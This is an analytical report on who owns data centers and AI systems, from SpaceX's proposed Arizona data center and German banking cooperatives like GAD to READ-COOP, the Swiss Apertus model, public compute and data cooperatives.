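### SpaceX's proposal in Arizona

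Sulphur Springs Valley Electric serves more than 60,000 connections in parts of four counties, according to Silicon Ranch (2023), a solar developer that has worked with the cooperative. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, wants to build a data center called Colossus 3 in the cooperative's territory, beside a power plant near Willcox. The data center would be Arizona's largest, according to Migoya (2026) in *SpaceX proposes massive data center in southern Arizona*.

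SpaceX's updated application of November 30, 2026, describes up to nine computing buildings that would need about 6 gigawatts when complete. SpaceX wants to start building the first of four phases in April 2027 (De Leon 2026, *Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission*). Sulphur Springs would sell SpaceX the power, which Arizona Electric Power Cooperative (AEPCO), a power-supply cooperative, would buy on the wholesale market. Six gigawatts is enough for roughly 2.4 to 4.2 million homes, at least 40 times Sulphur Springs' number of connections. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said that was close to 20% of the state's generating capacity (Davis 2026, *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk*).

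SpaceX has changed the benefits it advertises several times. On November 12 it said members' bills could fall by up to 20%, and on November 25 it said residential rates could fall by up to 40%. On its website, it promises all members a cut of 10% to 40% for the life of the project. In the application, the same range applies only to "qualified" residential accounts and depends on state approval, funding and a contract still under negotiation. Sulphur Springs estimates a reduction of about 20%, and it wrote in its letter in the application that the benefits "are not guaranteed" (De Leon, 2026, *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing*).

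SpaceX also advertises $260 million a year for Sulphur Springs members. Its website says this comes on top of the lower bills, but SpaceX told De Leon that the figure includes them, along with capital credits and money for the cooperative's charitable foundation. The total comes to about $4,300 a year for each connection, which sounds implausible until one considers how much power the site would use. Running constantly, it would consume about 52.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year:

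$260 million ÷ 52.6 billion kilowatt-hours = about half a cent per kilowatt-hour

A large customer could plausibly pay that much extra, but the full amount would depend on SpaceX building and running the whole site. The 1.5-gigawatt first phase would bring in about $65 million at the same half-cent.

### Members question the board

On November 18, members came to the cooperative's monthly board meeting in Sierra Vista to object to the proposed SpaceX data center. The board extended its usual 10-minute comment period to 45 minutes. Most speakers opposed the project or demanded answers, according to *SSVEC members voice opposition to SpaceX data center at co-op board meeting* (De Leon, 2026). An AI model drafted that account from a transcript before De Leon edited it, but the Arizona Daily Star also found widespread opposition. *Southern Arizona residents blast SpaceX data center proposal*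 (Davis, 2026) reports complaints about energy, water, noise and wildlife at a public meeting in Sierra Vista.

Members' main financial worry was that the cooperative might borrow to build lines and substations and SpaceX might then leave. They asked for a written guarantee that homes and small businesses would never pay more because of the project. The grid upgrades would cost about $3.6 billion, including roughly $500 million for the first phase. If Sulphur Springs borrowed that $500 million at 5% over 30 years and SpaceX left, the payments would be $32.5 million a year, or about $540 per connection. AEPCO would probably bear part of the cost and spread it among its other member cooperatives, but the burden would still be heavy.

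SpaceX says it will pay for the upgrades in advance and post financial security before it receives any power. The cooperatives would own the new equipment, though, and prepayment would not settle two questions that members raised: who would maintain or remove the lines if SpaceX left, and whether supplying the site would force the cooperative to buy more expensive power for everyone.

Members were just as unhappy about secrecy. SpaceX's subsidiary Tombstone Resources had applied to the county on October 30 without mentioning SpaceX, and it was registered in Wyoming, where filings for that type of company don't list its owners. A SpaceX representative acknowledged the connection at a public meeting on November 4. Members complained that they were learning about the project from Facebook instead of from their cooperative, and asked whether directors had signed nondisclosure agreements. One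 asked whether the cooperative was "owned by members or owned by Musk?" Another asked the board to poll the members living closest to the site. A member of more than 50 years defended the board, pointing out that it could not approve or reject the data center.

Jason Bowling, the chief executive, said the cooperative had not endorsed the project. He agreed that protections for members had to be in enforceable contracts, "not just bullets on a PowerPoint slide", but said the potential benefits were substantial. He defended the secrecy, saying the cooperative owed confidentiality to members and prospective projects until a developer chose to go public. He said SpaceX would not be a member until it applied.

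Developers ordinarily want confidentiality because they compare several sites and don't want competitors to know their plans. But Bowling's position puts a prospective customer's interest in secrecy ahead of existing members' interest in knowing what their cooperative is negotiating. Members could not speak to the board until three weeks before the county hearing.

### The county and the state

The Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission was due to hold a hearing on the project on December 9. It could approve the project with or without conditions, reject it or postpone a decision, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to the county's elected supervisors. County staff recommended approval with 13 conditions. *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (De Leon, 2026) reports that SpaceX would need letters from both cooperatives before each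 phase, and could not connect that phase until the cooperatives confirmed that enough power was available. The conditions would also ban new wells for the project.

County staff had received more than 1,000 public comments and called them "overwhelmingly opposed." Letters against the project filled 2,672 pages, compared with 216 pages in favor. Staff nevertheless listed public input among the criteria the project met. Supporters included three state legislators and the mayor of Benson, a nearby city, while the City of Willcox said it was not opposed. *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026) confirms both the staff recommendation and the heavy opposition.

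Mayes asked the commission to wait until state and federal agencies finished their reviews. SpaceX replied that delaying the hearing would only push back the later approvals. On December 1 the county supervisors voted 3-0 to tell Mayes that her request deserved no more weight than a letter from any private citizen outside the county. Nearly all of the 15 speakers at that meeting criticized the letter or the board, or raised concerns about the project (De Leon, 2026, *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter*).

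The county's conditions would not require lower electric bills. Any reduction would depend on the contract between SpaceX and the two cooperatives, which the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's elected utility regulator, would have to approve. In August 2026 the commission adopted a faster process for such contracts at the request of Sulphur Springs, AEPCO and four other cooperatives. Its staff must check whether a contract is in the public interest, whether its rates are reasonable, and whether any other class of customers would subsidize the new class, according to the commission's *ACC approves measure to ensure electric cooperative customers don't pay for large* (2026).

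The last test is close to the guarantee members asked their board for, and a state agency would apply it whether or not the board wanted it to. This may be harder than it sounds, because a contract that looks fair at signing can still leave members with costs if the data center closes early.

### Ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided nearly 40 local measures on data centers. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). The results probably overstate opposition nationwide, since people are most likely to organize a vote where they already dislike a project. None of the measures were in Arizona or Virginia.

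| Means of control in the SpaceX case | Who decides | What it can settle | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative election | Members across parts of four counties | Who negotiates the power contract | Whether SpaceX may build |
| State commission | Commissioners elected statewide | Whether the contract's terms are fair | Use of the land |
| County permit | Planning commission, then supervisors on appeal | Location, building size, water and conditions for connection | Members' bills |
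| Local ballot measure, where the law allows one | Voters in the town or county | Whether to allow data centers at all | Terms for a site just outside the boundary |

A ballot measure is a much more direct way to stop a data center than a cooperative election, because voters decide on the data center itself and do not have to wait for enough directors' terms to expire. A cooperative election is better suited to getting a good price and protecting members from losses, provided that members can see the contract or at least elect someone who has. The electorates also differ, since Sulphur Springs members in Graham, Pima and Santa Cruz counties would share the financial consequences of the SpaceX contract but cannot vote for the Cochise County supervisors.

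A town's refusal also applies only within its limits, so a developer can build nearby instead. In 2025, after fierce public opposition, Tucson's city council ended talks on annexing the site of another data center, Project Blue, but the developer went ahead just outside the city limits, as AZ Luminaria (2025) reported. That December, the Arizona Corporation Commission voted four to one to approve the project's power contract with Tucson Electric Power, an investor-owned utility, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). In cooperative territory, a developer that moved a few miles to avoid a town's ban would often still be in the same cooperative's service area and have to negotiate with the same board for power.

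## GAD: a data center owned by German cooperative banks

GAD (Gesellschaft für automatische Datenverarbeitung, or "company for automatic data processing") was a cooperative in Münster that operated from 1963 to 2015. Through it, several hundred German cooperative banks owned the data centers that ran their accounts. By contrast, if SpaceX builds in Arizona, the local electric cooperative will sell it power, but SpaceX will own the computers.

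The banks, called Volksbanken and Raiffeisenbanken, are mostly local lenders and are themselves cooperatives, so GAD was more like a power-supply cooperative than a distribution cooperative. A household could be a member of its bank, and the bank was a member of GAD, but the household had no direct vote on how GAD ran its computers.

### Forty-five banks to a mainframe

Small banks need much the same accounting software as large ones, and few could afford to write it alone. GAD wrote the software, ran it and trained the banks' staff to use it. At the end of 2008 it served 447 banks with ten IBM mainframes and 1,855 smaller servers. The GAD group had revenue of €613 million that year, according to the Geographische Kommission für Westfalen's *Die GAD eG in Münster*. IBM reported a load of more than seven million transactions a day in a customer profile from a time when GAD had about 490 banks.

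GAD grew partly by absorbing similar organizations. In 2001 it merged with the cooperative computing center for northern Germany (Ratiodata, 2016). In 2005 it closed its offices in Lehrte, Koblenz, Oldenburg and Hamburg and moved about 320 jobs to Münster, where it opened another data center in 2010. It also owned all or part of companies that handled card payments, telephone banking and network connections. Some of them sold to customers outside the banking group.

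GAD had to buy new generations of machines regularly, but its income was probably quite dependable. A bank's accounts, branch terminals and staff training all depended on GAD's software, so leaving was slow and costly. When the banks eventually changed systems, moving them all took about four years. The banks' dependence on GAD would have made it easier for GAD to plan large purchases, much as an all-requirements contract helps a power-supply cooperative borrow for a plant.

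### Members with large bills

German law gives each member of a cooperative one vote unless the bylaws provide otherwise. If most members are themselves cooperatives, the bylaws may give more votes to members that contributed more capital, so GAD's banks may not have had equal votes.

The banks had good reason to use their votes. GAD's 2008 revenue came to about €1.4 million per bank, although some came from other customers. A 5% cut in a bill of that size would save a bank about €69,000 a year, enough to pay someone to study GAD's accounts. A 5% cut in electricity bills would have saved the average American cooperative household about $61 in 2006. The banks also employed people who understood budgets, contracts and computer systems.

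In 2005 about 250 directors and executives from the banks and the computer industry attended a discussion of the banks' data centers in Münster (Genossenschaften für Rheinland und Westfalen, 2005). The banks wanted lower costs, and service standards with penalties if the data centers missed them. The trade publication bank intern (2005) reports that one panelist promised to look into the penalties and sympathized about costs, but pointed out that the banks were getting much more computing than before. These member banks were more involved than the members of electric cooperatives, who are hard to get to vote at all.

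### Four conditions

In *Cooperative Data Centers*, Merk (2026) uses GAD's history to explain when such a cooperative can form. Merk, a researcher at CNRS, France's national research organization, finds four conditions: members have to gain efficiency, share risk, get some legal or financial advantage, and trust the cooperative culture around them.

Sharing mainframes was efficient and let the banks divide the cost and risk of expensive systems, but it also made them depend on the same ones. A GAD manager told IBM that any interruption could have serious consequences for the banks. American electric cooperatives had the financial advantage of federal loans, and an AI cooperative would need to find some equivalent.

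Trust seems to have helped with GAD's 2001 merger. A panelist at the Münster discussion said it had gone efficiently because the two organizations had already worked together for years. GAD's later merger with Fiducia, the data center company for cooperative banks in southern and eastern Germany, took nine years to arrange.

Merk planned to combine historical documents with interviews of people who had been involved with GAD. In the published plan, the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers*, Merk set out to show that cooperative data centers were economically viable and could grow. Merk's eventual conclusion is more cautious and therefore more persuasive, holding that the model works only with stable financing, concrete benefits for members and governance that can cope with growth. Merk argues that a cooperative can drift toward demutualization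 as costs rise and the market consolidates.

GAD lasted 52 years, but one case cannot show which of the four conditions a new cooperative could do without. *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025) compares six cooperatives whose members pool data rather than computers. It also identifies funding and members' incentives as likely influences on whether a cooperative survives. Its other two factors are the cooperative's setting and its dependence on large companies' technology. GAD owned its data centers but relied on IBM for its mainframes.

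### Nine years of merger talks

GAD served the northwest of Germany, and Fiducia, based in Karlsruhe, served the rest. Each maintained a complete banking system, so the country's cooperative banks paid for much of the same work twice. In 2005 *Genossenschaften für Rheinland und Westfalen* concluded that there was room for only one cooperative provider. But a merger would save much less unless one group of banks gave up its software, and the banks had recently rejected a full migration as unaffordable.

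According to the geographer Heineberg, merger talks between GAD and Fiducia began in 2006, failed, and resumed in 2010. The federal competition authority approved a merger in May 2012, but negotiations collapsed two months later. They restarted at the end of 2013, and in October 2014 both supervisory boards voted unanimously to merge. GAD's members and Fiducia's shareholders then approved the merger. German law requires three-quarters of the votes cast at a cooperative's meeting for such a merger, so a bare majority of GAD's members could not have forced it on the rest.

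Heineberg gives cost savings as a main aim. Hauswald and Hünnebeck (2013), in *Banking im Zeitalter der Cloud*, also argued that neither a single bank nor a central provider like GAD could still meet mobile users' rising expectations with conventional computing. Both worked for GAD, and Hauswald ran its cloud project, so they had an interest in the new approach. In *Innovationsschub für die genossenschaftliche Banken-IT*, written after the merger, the merged company's chairman, Bruns (2015), added the pressures of low interest rates, the cost of regulation and competition from start-ups.

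Bruns promised savings of about €125 million a year once all the banks used one system. With some 1,100 banks, the average saving would be:

€125 million ÷ 1,100 banks = about €114,000 per bank per year

To get there, just over 400 former GAD banks had to replace their software, bank21, with a version of Fiducia's. Groups of five to seven neighboring banks prepared together for several months and switched on the same weekend. The plan included more than 60 such groups. The merged company's profit fell from €31.1 million in 2017 to €6.5 million in 2018, partly because it compensated banks that had switched.

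It finished the migration and turned off bank21 in 2020, somewhat later than Bruns had planned. In its management report for that year, Fiducia & GAD said that it had been passing on the full €125 million a year in savings since October 1 through a new price model. The figure is the company's own estimate and depends on what two separate providers would have spent. It would still be substantial, at about 8% of the company's 2018 revenue.

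### Did the banks lose control?

The merged company, now called Atruvia, is a stock corporation (Aktiengesellschaft). In the Good Robot podcast interview *The Battle Over Data Centers with Tara Merk*, Merk describes Fiducia as non-cooperative and says GAD lost its cooperative status by merging with it. The research plan calls Fiducia "a corporate competitor."

That is accurate about the legal form but misleading about who owned the new company. GAD's banks had demutualized their data center in the legal sense without handing it to outside investors. Bruns called the cooperative banks the new company's owners and said the savings would go back to them as lower prices, "according to the cooperative principle," as he put it in German. The company's profits were also small, at 2% of revenue in 2017 and 0.4% in 2018, roughly what one would expect of a company that exists to serve its owners rather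 than pay them dividends.

GAD's members had owned all of it, but they made up less than 40% of the banks in the merged company, which mainly kept the system the other banks already used. Shares in a stock corporation, and the votes that come with them, are usually easier to transfer than membership in a cooperative. The banks therefore had less protection against a future sale, although in the meantime most of the control that GAD's members lost went to other cooperative banks.

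If this was a failure, it was different from those at Pedernales and Cobb, where insiders exploited members who could not see what was happening. GAD's members could judge the proposal themselves, had years to do so, and chose lower costs over keeping their own cooperative. Attentive members can make a cooperative harder to exploit, but they may also be quicker to give it up when another arrangement is cheaper.

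### DATEV kept the cooperative form

Tax practitioners in Nuremberg founded DATEV as a cooperative in 1966, three years after GAD, to process their clients' bookkeeping. It is now the leading supplier of software to German tax advisers and also runs cloud services, and it is still a cooperative. The need for one large computing system therefore does not explain why the merged company had to be a stock corporation.

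| | GAD, 2008 | Fiducia & GAD, 2018 | DATEV, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Cooperative | Stock corporation | Cooperative |
| Main owners | Cooperative banks | Cooperative banks | Tax advisers, auditors and lawyers |
| Banks served, or members | 447 | 878 | 40,296 |
| Revenue | €613 million | €1.63 billion | €1.65 billion |
| Revenue per bank or member | €1.4 million | €1.9 million | €41,000 |

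Revenue per bank or member is higher than what the average bank or member paid, because all three also sold to other customers. DATEV's revenue is about the same as that of GAD's successor, so size alone does not force a computing cooperative to convert.

A likelier explanation is that DATEV had no counterpart like Fiducia to merge with. GAD covered one region, and its members belonged to a national banking group that was paying for two systems. Fiducia, the obvious partner, was already a stock corporation. DATEV serves tax advisers across the country, so its members had no comparable saving to gain from a merger.

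DATEV also suggests that a computing cooperative may not need a small number of large members. It has more than 40,000 members, many more than a typical electric cooperative. But they are professionals who do broadly similar jobs and use its software for their work, so a bad product wastes their time and money every day. Households that share a data center might have much less in common, and most would probably use it for only a small part of their lives.

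### Looking for community data centers

Researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute, including Merk, are studying whether a wider community could own a data center. Their workshops have brought together more than 130 people in four countries, according to the institute's *Community Data Centers*. Participants have proposed a data center made of glass, school classes that set up their own servers, and local email accounts for everyone in a postal code. Others suggested using the waste heat for a pool or greenhouse, or running the computers on solar power and switching them off at night.

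Merk told The Good Robot that the workshops usually run into the problem of financing, and that people often suggest bringing in the public sector. Several workshops took place at technology conferences, including one on cooperative AI, so the participants' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how many ordinary residents would join or pay.

Merk's more practical precedent is wind power. In some German towns, residents who objected to a turbine became co-owners, received part of the income and grew proud of the turbine. The comparison is useful for winning local consent, but less so for finding customers. A turbine can feed its power into an existing grid, while a community data center has to attract people who want its particular services and keep them as larger companies cut prices or improve their products.

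By July 2026 the researchers had sorted community data centers into four types, which DWeb Camp's *Community Data Centers* (2026) lists as civic public infrastructure, community commons, distributed networks and symbiotic infrastructure. The categories are broad because people disagree about what counts as a community data center. Rainer Rehak, one of the researchers, told Rice that some would accept a city-run center while others want no state involvement. *Community-owned data centers for sustainable resilient futures*, a proposal by Rehak, Zehner and colleagues for a discussion session, still lists the customers and the business model among the questions to settle. GAD had an answer to both because it began with a group of banks that needed the same work done.

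Of the examples already in operation, Wobcom belongs to a city and Nubo to its customers. Rice describes the Swiss provider Infomaniak as a workers' cooperative whose waste heat warms 6,000 households. It says customers may eventually be able to own parts of the business, but for now they don't. The institute plans further case studies, a prototype and a feasibility study, which should give a better idea of the costs.

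Customers can also own a computing service without owning the building. Hostsharing, a German cloud cooperative founded in 2000, sells only to its members. At the end of 2020, it had 250 members and nine part-time employees. Its revenue that year was about €255,000, or roughly €1,000 per member. Its computers are in a Berlin data center run by NTT, a large telecommunications company, so the members don't have to pay for a building, but they depend on NTT for space, power and cooling.

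## AI compute and models under cooperative or public ownership

GAD's banks used the computers they owned, voted on how GAD ran them and kept the savings. AI projects often separate these benefits. A person may have a share of the profits, a right of access to the chips or the finished model, or a vote on how developers build and use the model, without having the others. Members of an electric cooperative have all three, through capital credits, electric service and board elections, though the vote is often weak.

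Which part of an AI system a community owns also matters. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes between data, compute, models, energy, and the shared tools that developers use to build and test models. A community can own one of these and depend on outsiders for the rest. When a company releases an open-weight model, for example, anyone can run it, but the company still has the data and chips needed to make the next one.

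### READ-COOP: one member per thousand accounts

Transkribus is an AI service that turns images of old handwriting into searchable text. Universities developed it with €10.6 million in European Union grants, and when the grants ended in 2019 they founded a cooperative, READ-COOP, in Innsbruck, Austria, to keep it running. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year-long search found no other cooperative that develops and runs its own AI platform for others to use. Eight of the paper's nine authors were members of READ-COOP, so it is an insiders' account.

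An individual pays €250 for a share, which carries one vote, and €62.50 a year after that. An institution needs four shares for its first vote and can have at most five votes, which cost €5,000. A national archive can therefore have at most five times as many votes as an individual historian, however much it invests.

In October 2024 Transkribus had 235,000 user accounts, but READ-COOP had 227 members. Membership has since passed 250, according to READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past*. An electric cooperative normally enrolls every customer as a member, while most Transkribus users open an account, get some free credits and pay for more if they need them, but have no vote.

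Those users also provide most of the cooperative's money. Annual membership fees would bring in about €38,000 at the 2024 rates. The rest has to come from page credits, subscriptions and large contracts with archives. READ-COOP had the equivalent of 21 full-time employees in 2024, and staff costs had reached 85% of turnover before it cut jobs early that year.

READ-COOP's members are fairly active. In 2025, 29% attended the annual meeting or sent a proxy, while turnout at most electric cooperatives is under 10%. The comparison favors READ-COOP because its members all chose to join. READ-COOP's turnout was 62% in 2020, when it had only 55 members. Members vote on the cooperative's statutes and policies and oversee its finances. They also discuss prices and new features with the staff at monthly meetings. The board, which must include at least two employees, appoints the executive directors.

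READ-COOP members get discounts and free credits but no dividends, because the cooperative's *Join us, become part of the revolution of handwritten text recognition* rules out distributing profits. Members do not get the models either. A user who trains a model on an archive's letters can export the transcripts but cannot take the model elsewhere. Terras and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that a large company could copy anything READ-COOP published and destroy its income.

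Thibault Clérice, a researcher at the French institute Inria, reviewed the first version of the article and did not approve it. He argued that Transkribus's models were no more open than OpenAI's, and that READ-COOP also sold models improved with its users' data. He doubted that the cooperative form explained the platform's success, since Transkribus was the first service of its kind and users found it hard to leave. The revised article acknowledges that READ-COOP may be an outlier. Still, READ-COOP has survived for seven years after its grants ended, which is useful evidence that members can own a specialized AI service, at least when someone else has paid to develop it.

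### Apertus: free to copy, with no vote

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Anyone may download it, but its users have no vote on what its developers do next. The developers published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what went into the model and, with enough chips, train it again.

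Few could afford to. Schlag (2026), in slides on the project, describes two models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with up to 4,096 chips. Training took three months, according to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*. That comes to roughly:

4,096 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 8.8 million chip-hours

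If renting such a chip cost $2 an hour, the final training would cost about $18 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The developers did not have to rent because they used Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 of these chips. The group of federal institutions that includes both universities also gave the wider Swiss AI Initiative 20 million francs in 2023.

Schlag gives several reasons for a public model, including legal compliance, independent research, training students and letting organizations keep their data on their own machines. Schlag also objects in the slides that "Model Behaviour Is Authored by Few Behind Closed Doors". Apertus is developed more openly, but few people still shape its behaviour. Engineers and researchers at the three institutions update the model, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, and the Swiss AI Initiative has a steering committee.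 Swiss voters can influence them only through the government that funds them.

People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), though one user can download a model many times and never use it. A local company adapted the smaller version for the canton of Ticino (EPFL, *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). In September 2026, the Swiss company Proton added the latest version, Apertus 1.5, to its AI assistant. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use, a year after the release.

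Ibrahim quotes complaints from some early users that Apertus was "unusable" and could not answer basic questions. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap with its rivals, but weaknesses on key tasks still make it hard for it to compete.

These complaints support a broader objection that small public models are poor value. Companies already give away open-weight models, so a town that wants a chatbot can download one without taxpayers funding its training. Governments might serve the public better by spending the same money on adapting those models to local needs. But a company can stop releasing its models and need not disclose what it trained them on. Apertus is hard to justify as a general chatbot when there are free alternatives. It makes more sense for research and for narrow jobs like Ticino's, where a government may want to know what the model was trained on and run it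 in-house.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) plan to update their model regularly over the coming years. A national model will need these updates because a model that is adequate one year may be obsolete the next. Each new version requires more public money.

### Public computers for researchers

Other governments have funded computers and left the choice of models to researchers. The European Union's EuroHPC program runs publicly owned supercomputers across its member states and since 2024 has adapted some of them for AI. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource is meant to give researchers computing time and data through a single portal. In both cases, as Garrido-Merchán points out, officials decide who is eligible and how much time they get, so users have no role in governance.

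New York's Empire AI gives some control to the institutions that use it. It is a consortium of public and private universities and research institutes, including Columbia, Cornell and the state and city university systems, with its computers at the University at Buffalo. It started in 2024 with a planned budget of over $400 million, up to $275 million of it from the state and the rest largely from donors and members. Researchers at the member institutions may use the computers. Ordinary New Yorkers help pay for the computers but can't use them or vote on how they are used, so Empire AI, like GAD, resembles a power-supply cooperative.

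California's equivalent, CalCompute, is still a plan. Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, calls for a consortium of academics, labor representatives, public-interest groups and technology experts to design a public computing cluster. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only after legislators fund it. The consortium would give people other than researchers a say in the design, though they would not choose their own representatives.

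Chips are harder to share than models. Many people can copy the same weights without interfering with one another, but two people cannot use all of the same chip at once, so someone must decide who goes first. Chips are also easy to meter and withhold, which Garrido-Merchán gives as one reason shared ownership of them is so rare.

### Do data cooperatives need their own computers?

People without chips may still have data that AI developers want. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) defines a data cooperative as a member-owned organization to which people voluntarily contribute data. Members still own their individual records, share the benefits, and decide together how others use the data. A data cooperative differs from a data trust, where trustees make the decisions, and from a data union, which mainly bargains with outside buyers.

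A good reason to make these decisions jointly is that individual consent has limits. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who uploads their DNA to a genealogy site and also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to it. The paper's case studies include a data exchange for credit unions, a food platform in the Indian state of Kerala and a cooperative for web users. The founders and executives of these projects wrote the case studies, which are therefore better evidence of what people are trying than of whether it works.

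Garrido-Merchán argues that a data cooperative can last only if it also has an arrangement for compute. Suppose 10,000 farmers pool their soil and harvest records. They can vote on who sees the records, but without compute they cannot train a model on them. If they license the data to a company that has chips, the company would own the model and could charge the farmers to use it. The farmers could refuse to renew the license, but by then the company would already have trained its model on their data. With their own computers, or reliable access to someone else's, the farmers could train the model themselves and decide who may use it.

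The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Garrido-Merchán rates types of institution against eight principles that the economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. These principles include clear membership, monitoring, penalties that rise with the offense, and a say for users in changing the rules. Garrido-Merchán based the ratings on personal judgment and calls them "a map, not a measurement". Nobody tracked how long actual data cooperatives lasted with and without compute.

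One of the article's main examples of a durable combination is BLOOM, a language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer and released in 2022. BLOOM shows that volunteers and a government can finish a model together, but not that the collaboration could continue and produce better ones. READ-COOP fits the theory more closely because it has its users' transcripts, the servers and the models, but it also had EU grants and a head start.

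A cooperative may not need to own the computers, either. It could rent them, as Hostsharing rents space in Berlin, provided the contract kept the provider from using the data. Another option is federated learning, which works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends each participant, such as a hospital, a copy of the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records, using its own computers.
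3. The hospitals send back only the changes to the weights.
4. The coordinator averages the changes into a new shared model and repeats the process.

The records never leave the hospitals, and nobody has to buy a central cluster for the training. Members still need an agreement about who owns the finished model. They also need to vote on what it is for, or the coordinator will decide. A cooperative that only wants to control who sees its data, or to sell it at a fair price, may need hardly any compute.

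### A small server for a rural county

Most rural communities could run an existing model like Apertus, though they could not train one. A white paper from July 2026 proposes a cooperative in rural South Carolina that would serve farms, schools, clinics and local governments from its own small server. Members would have one vote each and elect a board. The cooperative would pay them any surplus it did not reinvest, in proportion to their use. It has no users or accounts yet.

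The server would have two consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each and cost $18,000 to $28,000 in total. It would run open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion weights, about the same sizes as Apertus. To specialize a model in farming or law, the cooperative would train a small set of extra weights, often less than 1% of the total, and load them when needed. Members could choose the model and the extra weights but would have no say in how the developer trained the original model.

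The author estimates that the cooperative would cost $75,000 to $95,000 in its first year and $30,000 to $40,000 a year after that, or about $260,000 over five years, compared with $600,000 for commercial AI for 60 professional users over the same period. The saving depends almost entirely on the subscription price. The $600,000 implies about $167 per user per month, but the white paper gives a range of $20 to $200.

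| Subscription price per user per month | Five-year cost for 60 users | Cheaper option, if the cooperative costs $260,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $72,000 | Subscriptions, by $188,000 |
| $72 | $259,000 | About equal |
| $150 | $540,000 | Cooperative, by $280,000 |
| $200 | $720,000 | Cooperative, by $460,000 |

At $20 a month each, the subscriptions would cost $14,400 a year, less than half of the cooperative's operating costs alone, so the cooperative would never break even.

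The cooperative's own estimated costs also look too low. The plan includes a general manager and four departments, but $30,000 to $40,000 a year would not pay for one full-time technician. Hiring one at $100,000 would raise the five-year cost to $760,000, more than the commercial services the cooperative is meant to undercut. Volunteers or an electric cooperative's existing staff could do some of the work, though the electric cooperative would still have to pay its staff for that time. The electricity estimate is too high. The white paper allows a few thousand dollars a year, but a machine drawing 1 to 1.5 kilowatts would use only about $900 to $1,600 of electricity a year at the prices it gives.

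A $200 subscription usually buys access to a company's best models, which this server is too small to run, so members would not be getting the same service for less money. The largest model in the plan would fill 40 to 43 of the server's 48 gigabytes, leaving little room for many people to use it at once. The cooperative would rent outside computers for demanding jobs.

The case for such a cooperative is therefore stronger on privacy than on cost. A clinic or school might reasonably pay more to keep its records on a local machine. The white paper also asks governments for grants and cheap loans. Rural electrification in the 1930s relied on government financing too, although the paper describes it as communities building the infrastructure themselves.

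### Sharing ownership with public bodies

Scholz and Tortorici, in *Cooperative AI?* (October 2025), doubt that cooperatives can pay for AI on their own. They propose mixed ownership, in which public institutions, cooperatives and grassroots movements share control. A city might provide money and legitimacy in return for a non-controlling stake. Governments could also give grants to worker-owned technology firms and require public services to use cooperative platforms. Cooperatives could pool their computers across regions. Scholz, a longtime advocate of cooperative online platforms, was also the reviewer who approved the revised article on READ-COOP.

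The essay starts from ownership, arguing that companies can ignore requests for transparency or fairness from people who have no power over them. That seems right as far as it goes, although a law can bind a company whoever owns it. The essay is more convincing about the problems with cooperatives, and is unusually frank about them for a work that advocates cooperative ownership. Mondragon, the large Spanish network of worker cooperatives, grew into a multinational in which most workers were not members. Some cooperative banks now have shares on stock exchanges. When African governments imposed cooperatives, the results were often disastrous because the cooperatives answered to officials instead of their members.

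The last example raises a problem for a plan that relies on public money. Scholz and Tortorici do not specify how many votes each owner would have, who would cover losses or what the computers would cost. A city with a minority stake could still control the cooperative if it provided most of the budget and could withdraw it. The Rural Electrification Administration dealt with this problem fairly well by lending to cooperatives instead of owning them. An AI cooperative could borrow in the same way, but its chips might be out of date before it had repaid a 25-year loan.

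### Sanders's public shareholding

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public a large stake in the leading AI companies. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they would pay in shares rather than cash. A public fund would hold the shares and eventually send Americans payments (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). The federal government would use the shares' votes and an equal number of board seats to block decisions it considered harmful and push for ones that benefit the public.

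The method of payment matters a great deal. If a company with 100 shares issues 50 new ones to the fund, the public owns a third of it:

public stake = new shares ÷ (old shares + new shares) = 50 ÷ 150 = 33%

For the public to own half of a company with 100 shares, the company would have to issue 100 new shares to the public, or its current owners would have to hand over 50 of theirs. Equal board seats suggest that Sanders means half. With exactly half the votes, the government could block a decision but would need support from other owners to pass one.

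The payments could be small for a long time. If the companies together paid $34 billion a year in dividends, the fund would receive half, or about $50 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A company that was losing money, or reinvesting all its profits in chips, would pay nothing. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would lose votes with each sale.

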